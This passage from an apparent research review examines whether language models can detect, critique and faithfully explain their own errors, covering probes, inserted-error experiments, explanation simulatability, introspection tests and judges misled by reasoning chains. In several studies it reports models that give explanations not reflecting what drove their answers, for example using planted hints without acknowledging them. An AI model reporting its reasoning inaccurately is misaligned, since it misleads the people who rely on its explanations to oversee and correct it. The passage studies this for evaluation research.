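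- **Generator (G):** take a single answer, with no choice.
- **Discriminator (D):** take the answer with the lower critiqueability score.
- **Critique (C):** have the model write a critique of each answer, have a person judge whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and take the answer with the less serious flaw.

One measure of success is how often the chosen answer beats a single answer from the same model, with ties counting as half. The generator scores 0.5 by definition. A perfect chooser scores only 0.75, because half the time the better of the two answers is the same one it is compared with, which counts as a tie. If the discriminator scored 0.62 and the critiques 0.58, the discriminator-critique gap would be 0.04.

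Another advantage of having a judge choose between two answers to the same question is that it can't do well just by recognising which questions are hard, as it could when rating answers to many different questions.

A person has to check the critiques because the model writes one even when the answer is perfect. This check also gives critique an advantage over discrimination, where no one tests the model's guesses. Suppose a model assigns a 30% chance to one digit of a sum being wrong. It would probably pass the answer if it only had to judge whether the sum was correct. In a critique, it can point out the digit, and the person will reject the answer if the digit is wrong.

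The researchers also tested four artificial tasks, in which a program checked the critiques instead of a person.

| Task | What a valid critique has to name | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries | A flaw that a person accepts | Positive |
| 3-SAT (choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause of a formula holds) | A clause that does not hold | Positive |
| Adding two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
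| Reading comprehension | A wrongly answered question and its correct answer | Negative |
| Sorting words alphabetically | A missing or extra word, or two words in the wrong order | Negative |

A positive gap means the model was better at picking out the worse answer than at naming a flaw in it. Saunders and colleagues suspect that the negative gaps come from the checking program and would turn positive if the model had to rate its own critiques, but they did not test this.

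On summaries, larger models were better at both detecting flaws and describing them, but the gap between the two abilities was about the same at every model size. On most of the artificial tasks, the gap may have shrunk as models got larger, but on reading comprehension it grew.

When people saw eight critiques of each answer, their choices improved but still seemed to fall short of the discriminator's, so one unlucky critique did not fully explain the summary gap.

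In a related test without people, the largest model had to tell honest summaries from deliberately misleading ones. Scoring the summaries directly always worked better than using the model's rating of its own best critique, however many critiques it could choose from. But that rating measured whether a critique was helpful, not how serious the flaw was. For one summary, every critique the model wrote was about the spelling of "principals", and it gave the best of them a helpfulness score of 0.73. It gave 0.79 to a criticism that another summary had left out an important fact about the story's world. Judged by these ratings, the two summaries would seem about equally bad.

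### What might the discriminator have detected?

OpenAI concluded in its summary of the research, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), that the models know about some problems they "can't or don't articulate". The paper itself raises the possibility that a discriminator instead recognises which contractor's writing style an answer resembles, and has learned that this contractor's summaries often have flaws. It would then be right to give the answer a worse score without having found any particular flaw, and the resemblance in style would not be an acceptable critique.

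The gap for summaries is therefore better read as an upper limit on what the models detected but failed to say, because some of it may come from good guessing. Saunders and colleagues did not separate guessing from unspoken knowledge of flaws.

The 3-SAT result is harder to explain this way, since a list of true and false values has no writing style that could give it away. But the discriminator might still use an overall pattern in the values without having found the clause that fails. People make such judgments too. The paper points out that anyone can tell a cat from a dog in a photograph, but that it is hard to say why a particular cat is not a dog.

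A model that can't state a flaw also needs a different remedy from one that can but doesn't. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) gives clear evidence of the second problem. Models rarely pointed out a false premise in a question on their own, but did so much more often when told to check for errors. A lack of instructions cannot explain the gap in Saunders and colleagues' study, where the models were explicitly told to name a flaw.

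*DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to people in crisis, gave 22 models the criteria for a good reply and had them compare replies that met a criterion with replies that did not. The models failed to tell them apart only 4.1% of the time. But when a model described what its own reply lacked and was then given that description, its new reply met the criterion only 53.2% of the time. The descriptions may have been poor, or the models may have failed to act on good ones.

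The models also often defended their omissions. In 39.4% of cases about practical resources, such as where to get help, they explicitly argued that the omission was right. A model can thus recognise a difference between two replies without treating it as a flaw.

### Using critiques to improve an answer

If a critique contains useful information, it should help the model write a better answer. Saunders and colleagues tested this by having models revise their summaries, either after reading their own critiques or without a critique. Both kinds of revision improved the larger models' summaries but did little or nothing for those of the smaller models.

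Revising with a critique appeared to work better than revising directly only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. A fairer comparison is with other methods that use the same amount of computation. Writing eight new summaries and keeping the one with the best critiqueability score worked about as well. Revising the original directly eight times and keeping the best revision may have worked even better, though the results were noisy.

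The discriminator also helped the critique method. After each revision, the model compared the critiqueability scores of the new and original summaries and could keep the original. Without this option, small models did exceptionally badly when they revised with critiques. Some of the apparent benefit of critiques therefore came from the scores rather than the written critiques. Later research has tested self-correction much more widely, with mixed results.

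### Reading correctness from activations

Researchers can also look for signs of an error inside the model with a probe, the kind of small classifier that Gulati and Wunder trained. It reads the model's activations (or hidden states), the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes each token. To build a probe for correctness, researchers collect many answers they know to be right or wrong and record the activations *h* at a chosen point in each. The simplest probes learn a weight for each number, so that *w* · *h* + *b* is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. Researchers then test the probe on questions it has not seen.

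The probe is trained separately on the model's activations, which doesn't change the model. A successful probe shows that the activations contain a pattern that correlates with correctness, but it doesn't show that the model uses the pattern or could report it.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, built such probes for six open reasoning models. These models often reach one answer, write "wait" or "alternatively", and try again. The researchers split each chain of thought at such words and had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, find the answer in each part and mark it right or wrong. They then used the probe to predict the mark from the reasoning model's activations at the end of that part.

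The probes worked well on mathematics. For an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama, the AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.84 on three sets of math problems, and 0.67 on logic puzzles. The probabilities were fairly well calibrated, with errors of 0.01 to 0.14 across all the models and tasks. But a probe trained on school mathematics scored only 0.56 on the logic puzzles, close to guessing, so it had not learned a general sign of correctness.

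The probes also found signs of correctness before the model had written its answer. One predicted whether the next answer would be right with about 65% accuracy a tenth of the way through the reasoning, and 79% at its best. About 77% of the model's answers in that test were right, so always predicting "right" would have been nearly as accurate, but the probe's AUROC also rose towards the end of the reasoning.

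Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to end the model's reasoning as soon as it put an answer's chance of being right above 90%. The model wrote 19% fewer tokens and its accuracy stayed at 88.6%. With a threshold of 85%, it wrote 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy was 88.2%. They conclude that reasoning models encode whether an answer is correct but do not make full use of it.

In the experiment, the models often kept working after reaching an answer that the probe rated highly, but they weren't asked whether the answer was right, so the experiment doesn't show that they were unable to say so. Gulati and Wunder did ask for verdicts, and for one model they could not establish that the probe ranked answers better overall than the model's own verdicts did. A probe can therefore perform well while containing little information that the model's verdict lacks.

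### Does the probe detect errors or hard questions?

Saunders and colleagues compared answers to the same question. Most studies of probes mix answers to many questions, which can make a predictor seem better at judging individual answers than it is. Suppose a model tries an easy problem ten times and gets it right nine times, and tries a hard problem ten times and gets it right once. A predictor that only identifies the problem gives all the easy attempts the same high score and all the hard ones the same low score. Its AUROC over the 20 attempts is 0.90, but within either problem it is exactly 0.5, because right and wrong attempts get the same score.

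In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) predicted whether each of 192,315 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was correct, based on the model's success in its other attempts at the same problem. The predictor used neither the solution itself nor any activations, and for most problems it had only one other attempt as input. Its AUROC was 0.873, as high as many published results for probes.

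Bulut also rebuilt a published probe that predicts success from the first few tokens of the reasoning. Across problems, its AUROC after four tokens was 0.849. When Bulut compared only attempts at the same problem, the AUROC fell to 0.496, no better than chance, and it stayed near chance at all ten points tested, up to 512 tokens. For three of the 22 problems, however, probes trained on that problem alone could predict the rare failures from the start.

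This doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues. Their probes read the activations just after the model reached an answer, a better place to find information about that answer than the first four tokens. The same chain of thought could also contain both right and wrong answers. But they did not compare their probes with a predictor that saw only the question, and Bulut expects this comparison to shrink their results substantially. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) calls for the same comparison in all such research, because a probe is evidence of self-knowledge only to the extent that it beats a classifier that uses features of the question, such as its subject, length or the year it mentions.

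At least one probe has distinguished right from wrong attempts at the same question better than chance. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, used a probe to read the activations of a 2.6-billion-parameter model over its first 48 tokens of reasoning on logic puzzles, before it had stated an answer. Given a right and a wrong attempt at the same puzzle, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, which can't be explained by some puzzles being harder than others.

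However, Kirin also trained another language model to read the same 48 tokens of text, and it predicted success about as well. Much of the information was therefore already visible in the text rather than hidden in the original model's activations. The same-question test was also inconclusive on school mathematics and on a second version of the original model.

A probe may also respond to whether a statement fits the text before it. *PAIR* (2026) tested this with AI agents whose earlier steps contained errors, using cases in which a step that agreed with the earlier text was wrong and a step that corrected it was right. Probes on hidden states became less reliable when the earlier text contained errors, but probes on the model's attention (which parts of the text it draws on) still did well. This matters for self-critique because a model reviewing its own faulty reasoning also has errors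 in the text before it.

### Errors inserted into the reasoning

A more direct approach is to plant an error and see whether the model notices. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this with Qwen3-4B and three versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The researchers started the model's reasoning with a passage that ended in 3 + 4 = 6 and let it continue. The model carried the error forward and concluded that Janet earns $20, but then gave the correct figure, $18, in its final answer.

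The first column of the table shows how often this happened on a set of school mathematics problems. The other columns show variations on the test.

| Model | Inserted error | Question hidden | Told to rely on its reasoning | Reasoning cut off after the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 20% | 12% | 12% | 81% |
| R1, 8 billion | 55% | 41% | 32% | 67% |
| R1, 14 billion | 77% | 62% | 55% | 78% |
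| R1, 32 billion | 74% | 67% | 63% | 80% |

The R1 models openly corrected the error in their reasoning less than 6% of the time. Phan and colleagues conclude that the models have a hidden critique ability, meaning that they detect the error without mentioning it and then correct it in the final answer. Phan and colleagues ruled out memorised answers as the explanation by repeating the test on rewritten problems, where the R1 models still recovered about 70% of the time.

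But the model may never have detected the error and may just have redone an easy sum correctly. Their controls don't exclude this simpler explanation. In the ducks example, the model works through the problem again in its final answer and writes 3 + 4 = 7. Hiding the question doesn't prevent this, because the faulty reasoning still contains the numbers. The results in the last column also fit this explanation, since the model then has to do the rest of the calculation in its final answer.

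The models' own errors are another reason for doubt. When their reasoning on the same kind of problem was wrong, they still reached the right final answer only about 5% to 11% of the time. A model that can add 3 and 4 will easily get past an error that someone else inserted, but if it misunderstood the problem, it will usually make the same mistake when it tries again.

The researchers also trained a probe to distinguish normal runs with correct reasoning from runs in which the model had recovered from an inserted error, and it did so almost perfectly. To check that it was not merely detecting the inserted error, they applied it to runs in which the model had not recovered from the error. It labelled 64% to 68% of these as recovered, which Phan and colleagues describe as close to the 50% expected from guessing. A probe that detected only recovery should have labelled almost none of them that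 way, so much of what it detects is probably the faulty reasoning itself.

A second probe did separate recovered from unrecovered runs, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99 on school mathematics. But it used activations averaged over the whole final answer, which contained either the corrected sum or the wrong one. The probe could therefore separate the runs even if the model had not detected the error before writing that answer.

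The strongest evidence comes from changing the model's activations. Phan and colleagues subtracted the average activations in normal runs from those in recovered runs and called the difference a critique vector, *v*. They then added a multiple of it to the activations while the model worked, changing *h* to *h* + α*v*. A positive α should make the model more critical and a negative one less so. The tokens most closely associated with the vector included "Wait", "Nope" and "wrongly".

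With α at 1, all four models got better at finding the first faulty step in other mathematical solutions, and overall accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points. With α at −1, it fell by 1 to 4 points. Adding the model's representation of the word "wrong" had no consistent effect. The vector therefore affects how well the models find errors, which an ordinary probe can't show. Kirin tested several ways of using a probe's signal to improve the answers a model generates, and none worked.

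Even so, the vector may represent a general tendency to doubt rather than knowledge of a particular error. Qwen3-4B sometimes rejected more correct solutions when the researchers added the vector. Such a tendency can make a model look for an error that it is already able to state. In one of the researchers' examples, the largest R1 model checked a solution that contained 7 + 2 + 20 = 30 and wrote that it looked correct. With the vector added, it wrote "hold on", did the sum again and named the error.

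## Are the explanations specific, and do they show what drove the verdict?

An explanation is vague if it would fit many different answers or verdicts, so that reading it does little to narrow down what the model will say next. Suppose an answer to the bookstore problem gets all three products right but adds them up to $295 instead of $280. A judge that rejects it could write either of these critiques:

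- "The general approach is sound, but the answer contains some inaccuracies and its reasoning could be clearer."
- "The answer adds $100, $90 and $90 and gets $295. The correct sum is $280."

The first critique would fit almost any wrong answer to a math problem, and a harsh judge might write it about a correct one. The second fits only answers with this mistake, and a reader can check it by adding three numbers. The reader can also predict that the judge would accept the same answer if it ended in $280.

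A specific critique may still be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect what produced the verdict. For example, the judge might reject an answer because it is short, and identify the wrong sum only when it has to give a reason. The critique would still be true and would help someone fix the answer, but it would be a poor guide to how the judge treats other short answers. A critique may also omit flaws that the judge detected.

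### Planted reasons

Nobody can look up the true reason for a model's verdict, but researchers can test faithfulness by planting a reason. They add a cue to the prompt, such as a hint that the answer is B, then check whether it changes the model's answer and whether the model's explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues published one such test in 2023. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models in these tests mostly gave other justifications for their biased answers. When researchers planted hints, the models used them but acknowledged this in only a minority of their chains of thought. The survey compares this with experiments by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, whose participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

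The planted-cue method works only if the model follows the cue. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out that strong models follow such cues less and less often, so the tests find fewer failures even if the explanations are no more faithful. The method also detects only one omission, and doesn't measure how much a reader can learn from the rest of the explanation.

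### Predicting the model's next answer

Another test, called simulatability, is whether an explanation helps someone predict how the model will answer related questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca, because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it is not. Chen and colleagues worry that a reader with a wrong picture of a model may misuse it or trust it too much, citing Ye and Durrett (2022).

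In their experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered questions and explained their answers. The researchers then had the models write follow-up questions for each explanation, and a reader decided what answer, if any, the explanation implied. For example, if the follow-up question is "Can pigs use chopsticks?", the explanation "omnivores can use chopsticks" implies yes, but "omnivores can eat meat" doesn't imply an answer. The researchers dropped questions whose answers the explanation didn't imply. Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the model's answer matched the reader's.

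One task was StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. In the other, the model acted as a judge and had to pick which of two replies people preferred. The readers were people for StrategyQA and GPT-4 for the preference task.

| Model and task | Precision, explanation first | Precision, answer first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, StrategyQA | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4, StrategyQA | 81.1% | 83.9% |
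| GPT-3.5, preferences | 86.3% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4, preferences | 93.0% | 91.5% |

StrategyQA questions have only two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time, and about 80% is not very high. The measure does respond to bad explanations, since precision fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers made a model explain the answer it had not chosen.

Chen and colleagues expected explanations to be more precise when they came before the answer and could influence it, but the order made no clear difference. This may be because the model answers the follow-up question separately. Even if the first explanation determined the first answer, nothing makes the model apply the same principle to the follow-up.

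People also rated each explanation's plausibility, based on its factual correctness and logic. These ratings barely correlated with precision on StrategyQA and the preference task (0.01), although the raters agreed with each other moderately (0.39). Training models to write explanations that people approve of may therefore not make the explanations better guides to what the models will do.

Precision doesn't capture vagueness, because the researchers dropped the questions to which an explanation implied no answer. A very vague explanation could get perfect precision on the few questions left. The share of dropped questions is only a rough measure of vagueness, because it also depends on how well the models wrote the questions. On StrategyQA, readers could infer an answer to only 59% of the follow-up questions, even though the models had tried to write questions that the explanation would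 answer. For the preferences, readers could infer an answer to 79%.

### With and without the explanation

A reader might predict many of the model's answers correctly without any explanation, and Chen and colleagues did not measure how many. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had a weaker and a stronger language model predict answers to follow-up questions before and after seeing the explanation. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points on average and the stronger model's by about 15. They also helped people. For the two models, explanations written after the answer helped as much as chains of thought did.

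Part of the gain may come from the weaker model guessing more often when it has explanations. Without them, it was right only 40.5% of the time on one set of yes-or-no questions. That is worse than random guessing, apparently because the model could decline to predict, which counted as an error.

Mayne and colleagues ran a much larger test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model made yes-or-no decisions about cases described in a few lines, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. Five other models then predicted its decision on a second case from the same dataset, which differed from the first in at most two features. They always saw the first decision, and predicted the second once with the model's explanation of the first and once without it. The test used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets.

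The researchers divided the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the normalised gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. A vague explanation scores close to zero because the predictors are about as accurate without it, and a misleading one scores below zero.

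Explanations helped for every model, with a normalised gain of 11% to 37%, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. Across models, the normalised gain averaged 43% on a diabetes dataset but only 6% on moral dilemmas about which pedestrians a car should spare. In one dilemma, going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

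An explanation like this misleads anyone who takes the stated principle seriously. In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because a model whose decisions vary from run to run can't be predicted perfectly. For Qwen3-32B, this randomness limited the possible gain to 78%, but the actual gain was 36%, so most of the shortfall had other causes.

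Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had made the same decision. The table shows the normalised gain in each case, averaged over three models per family.

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
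| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanation was always better than another model's, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have knowledge about themselves that outsiders lack. But the other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of what the predictors learned was probably not specific to the model. Any capable model that thinks a patient has heart disease can list the features that point to it, and these will often be the features that mattered to the first model too.

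These models made decisions about patients and employees, not about whether an answer was correct. The preference task in Chen and colleagues' study is closer to judging answers, but it used much older models and had no comparison condition without explanations.

### Reports that shift with the wording

Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested a different kind of self-explanation, in which models report on their own state. He argues that a faithful report should not change if only the wording around the task changes. He gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 an impossible task, in which a program rejected every submission and gave a new reason each time. With every action, the models had to describe their state and rate how unpleasant it was from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

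The models could also use a tool that supposedly cleared their internal caches and returned them to a neutral state, but it only replied that the reset was complete. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average, although none of them had completed the task. A neutral tool that checked the system's status had a much smaller effect, but for GPT-5.1 the difference between the two tools could have been due to chance.

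The tool's description affected the ratings more than its reply did. Ratings fell by 1.29 points when the tool had its original description but gave a neutral reply. Szeider then told the models to rate only their progress on the task and to treat words such as "baseline" as cosmetic. Gemini and Grok still lowered their ratings after using the tool, while Claude stopped using it.

Szeider offers two interpretations. The models may have written what fitted the story of a reset without any internal change, which would make the reports unfaithful. Or the description may have changed their internal state, as a placebo can reduce a patient's pain, and they reported the change accurately. His experiment can't distinguish the two. In either case, a lower rating wasn't evidence that the task was going better.

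The experiment bears only indirectly on critiques, because the ratings were not reasons for a verdict. It is more relevant to remarks such as "I have checked this carefully and am now confident", which a model might write because they suit the situation. Szeider suggests testing for this with a tool that is described as boosting confidence but does nothing.

### A fluent account of a mistake

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) tested whether models that describe their errors well also make fewer of them. Six models read three short handwritten answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" and had to match them to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. Lee chose answers that go against stereotypes. The 17-year-old wrote formally and cautiously, and the 45-year-old wrote about ice hockey tickets. After most sessions, Lee revealed the right matches and asked the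 model to explain its choices. The table gives the models' accuracy and confidence when they were told nothing about the source of the texts, and the number of explanations that mention stereotypes across all sessions with a reveal.

| Model | Correct | Stated confidence | Explanations mentioning stereotypes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
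| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

Guessing would give 33% accuracy. DeepSeek mentioned stereotypes by far the most often, yet it had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence. Lee concludes that a model's skill at diagnosing its own errors does not indicate how well it judges.

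GPT-4o and Grok made nearly as many errors as DeepSeek but rarely mentioned stereotypes, so the number of errors alone doesn't explain why DeepSeek mentioned them more often. However, Lee's conclusion depends heavily on DeepSeek. Among the other five models, the three more accurate ones mentioned stereotypes in 14% to 19% of their explanations, and the two less accurate ones in 2% to 4%.

DeepSeek also may not have been the most biased model. It matched the 17-year-old's text correctly in 4 of 42 sessions, compared with 8 each for Grok and GPT-4o, and the study used only three texts. Lee counted any explanation that contained a form of the word "stereotype", which does not measure how good the diagnosis was. The study shows that a model can describe a bias fluently and still have it, but not that fluent explanations are generally a bad sign.

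### Predictable but wrong

An explanation can help a reader predict a judge's behaviour even if the judge is often wrong. For example, a judge might always prefer the longer of two answers and explain that longer answers are more thorough. Anyone who reads this can predict nearly all its verdicts, but if the longer answer is better only half the time, the judge will be right only half the time. Its explanations would do very well in Mayne and colleagues' test without making its verdicts more accurate.

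Chen and colleagues' results show a milder version of this. In the preference task, the models picked the right reply 67% of the time, but their explanations had a precision of 89%. On StrategyQA, the figures were 76% and 80%. The explanations predicted the models' behaviour better on the task where the models made more errors, although the comparison is loose because the reader was GPT-4 in one task and a person in the other.

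DeepSeek's explanations may also have been accurate. If it stereotyped the writers and said so, a reader could predict that it would attribute the next formal text to an adult. But it wrote each explanation after the judgment, and each session started without memory of earlier ones, so the explanations couldn't improve its judgments.

In some sessions, Lee gave the models a related hint in advance, that writers may adapt their style to their audience, as a student does when writing for a teacher. The hint raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84%. DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 23% to 18%, a drop that could be due to chance. DeepSeek could name the problem afterwards, but a warning about it beforehand evidently didn't help.

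Szeider's results don't contradict those of Mayne and colleagues either. The predictors in Mayne and colleagues' study compared similar cases in similar wording, whereas Szeider added misleading wording to an unchanged task. A model's explanations could be informative when cases and wording are similar, and its reports could still shift when misleading wording is added.

A faithful explanation is useful to a developer even when it reveals that the judge used a bad rule. If it shows that the judge rejected an answer for being short, the developer can instruct the judge to ignore length and check whether its verdicts change. An explanation that cited a real arithmetic error with no effect on the verdict would hide the problem.

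### Does the model know more than an observer?

A model evaluating its own answer can find a wrong sum by checking the arithmetic, as any other reader could. To report that it guessed a date or nearly gave another answer, it would need knowledge of its own states. If models can't reliably observe those states, such reports add little, and another model might evaluate the answer just as well.

Researchers disagree about what counts as introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reserves the term for access to internal states, which excludes a model that learns about itself by reading its own transcripts. Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, set a stricter standard, under which the model must get information about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same computation or less.

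By this standard, the advantage Mayne and colleagues found for a model's own explanations is not decisive. The other models that wrote explanations had made the same decision on the case but had not studied the first model's decisions on other cases. An observer who had studied those decisions might have explained the first model's criteria better.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that current evidence does not establish introspection in a strong sense. In the first of two kinds of experiment they re-examined, researchers sort texts into groups based on a model's activations, and the model has to predict the group for new texts. They found that simple classifiers did as well or better using only the input, without the activations the model was supposedly observing. Bulut raises a similar objection to probes, which can appear to detect errors when they only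 recognise hard questions.

In the second, researchers add the activation pattern for a concept, such as "sushi", while the model is running, and ask whether it notices anything. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B often did, with few false alarms. Singh and colleagues then left the activations unchanged and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. Both models often reported this as tampering with their thoughts too. They failed to tell the two apart even when "textual manipulation" was one of the answers they could choose. They may have noticed only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models from the original experiment, and they don't claim that models are incapable of introspection.

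There is better evidence that models can report what drives their choices. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Plunkett and others in which GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini learned to choose flats, refrigerators and other things for 100 imaginary people. The researchers assigned each person random weights for five features, such as price or size, and trained the models only on example choices. When asked how much each feature mattered, the models gave weights that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with those that actually drove their choices. Without training on the example choices, there was almost no correlation (0.10 and −0.01). Training on accurate reports raised the correlations to about 0.75, even for kinds of choices that training had not covered.

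This is close to what a faithful explanation of a verdict requires. But the models may have stored facts about their preferences during training and recalled them later, rather than observing each decision as they made it. A judge that consistently favours long answers might be able to report that habit, but not why it was uncertain about a particular answer.

Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reran the concept experiments on many models in December 2026 and called the results "fairly messy". He found that other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection, which generally weakens the case for it. Only the companies that make the most promising models can test them directly, so he thinks it is up to researchers with access to show that those models are different.

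Even reliable introspection would not be enough for self-evaluation. A model could accurately report that it strongly favours one answer, and that answer could still be wrong, as with the models that Yax and colleagues tested on unfamiliar subjects.

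## Can written reasoning mislead the judge that reads it?

A judge that reads the reasoning behind an answer may spot a mistake in it. But the reasoning is also an argument for the answer, so it could persuade the judge to accept an error. A model that reviews its own work faces this risk whenever it can still see its earlier reasoning.

### With and without the reasoning

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) gave ten judges the answers of four reasoning models, either alone or with the chain of thought. Each judge had to reply "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, without writing any reasoning of its own.

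The table, calculated from the study's error rates, shows how often five of the judges accepted wrong and right answers. The answers were Qwen3-8B's responses to 500 factual questions, and only 23% were right.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: answer only | Wrong answers accepted: with reasoning | Right answers accepted: answer only | Right answers accepted: with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
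| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 84% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% | 74% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 89% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 91% | 56% |

Weaker judges accepted many more wrong answers when they read the reasoning. In one example, the question was who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video was. The reasoning gave the wrong album for the song, then gave the wrong woman, but it was consistent after the first error, and weak judges accepted the answer.

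Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges are more selective and can sometimes use the reasoning to find errors. With the reasoning, Claude's overall accuracy rose from 76% to 84%. But Claude also rejected many more right answers, which lowered its overall accuracy only a little because three-quarters of the answers were wrong. If its acceptance rates had stayed the same but half the answers had been right, its accuracy would have fallen from 81% to 74%.

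Results on harder mathematics were similar. On 140 answers, half of them right, none of the three strong judges became more accurate when they saw the reasoning, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 96% to 90%. On easy school mathematics, the Qwen3-8B judge appeared to improve from 75% to 95%, but only because it accepted 99% of the answers. Since 94% of the answers were right, accepting all of them would have given 94% accuracy.

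Reasoning from a stronger model misled even the strong judges. When DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the factual questions, GPT-4o accepted 17% of its wrong answers without seeing the reasoning and 87% after seeing it. The share rose from 12% to 63% for Claude, and from 18% to 94% when DeepSeek judged its own answers. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when it is wrong.

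To find out what the judges were responding to, the researchers inserted four true but irrelevant statements into Qwen3-8B's reasoning, such as the fact that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. When these came at the start, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18%, and DeepSeek's from 24% to 1%. The answers had not changed, and 45% of them were right, so both judges must have rejected more than half of the right ones. When the statements came at the end, GPT-4o still accepted 39%. Making the statements false lowered acceptance further for only some judges. The judges were thus more willing to accept the same answer when the reasoning was smooth than when it was clumsy.

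The judges might have done better if they had reasoned first. Jayarao and colleagues found that reasoning first made small Qwen 3 judges less sensitive to the order and length of the answers, irrelevant details, and claims about what most people prefer. They did not test whether it also protects a judge from a persuasive but wrong chain of thought.

### Judging an answer just after writing it

Tu and colleagues also had three Qwen 3 models each answer a question and immediately judge the answer, so that the model knew the answer was its own. The table shows the share of wrong answers each model accepted in this setup and when it acted as a separate judge.

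| Model | Right after answering | Separate judge, with reasoning | Separate judge, answer only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 49% | 49% | 42% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60% | 58% | 46% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 74% | 77% |

The two smaller models were about as lenient when they judged right after answering as when they judged separately and could see the reasoning. Tu and colleagues therefore attribute the leniency to the reasoning rather than to the model judging its own answer. The largest model fits this account less well, because it accepted slightly fewer wrong answers with the reasoning than without it, and fewer still when it judged right after answering.

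Apparent authorship also seems to influence the judge. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten frontier models and found that a model often rated the same output more favourably when the output's place in the conversation implied that the model had produced it, especially when it really had. Moving the review to a new conversation and leaving out the earlier reasoning would remove the influence of both the reasoning and the implied authorship.

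### When the last line contradicts the steps

A judge that reads a whole solution may still rely mostly on the last line. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models school mathematics problems with worked solutions and asked them for the answers. The steps in the solutions were correct, but Garcia had changed the number in the final line, such as "The answer is 24", to a wrong one.

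Qwen 2.5 3B answered 97% of 500 problems correctly when it saw the intact solution. When the solution's last line contained a planted wrong number, it answered 28% correctly and gave the planted number on 63%. It answered 6% correctly when it saw only the question, so it was evidently relying on the solution rather than solving the problem itself.

The model could often have worked out the answer from the steps. On 200 problems, it was right 58% of the time when the last line was missing. When Garcia added a more emphatic wrong line, it gave that wrong answer 87% of the time. In another test, it was right 95% of the time with wrong steps and a correct last line, but only 40% of the time with correct steps and a wrong last line.

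The position of the wrong answer also mattered. Qwen 2.5 7B followed it on 59% of problems when it came at the end of the solution, but on only 2% when it came in a header before the question.

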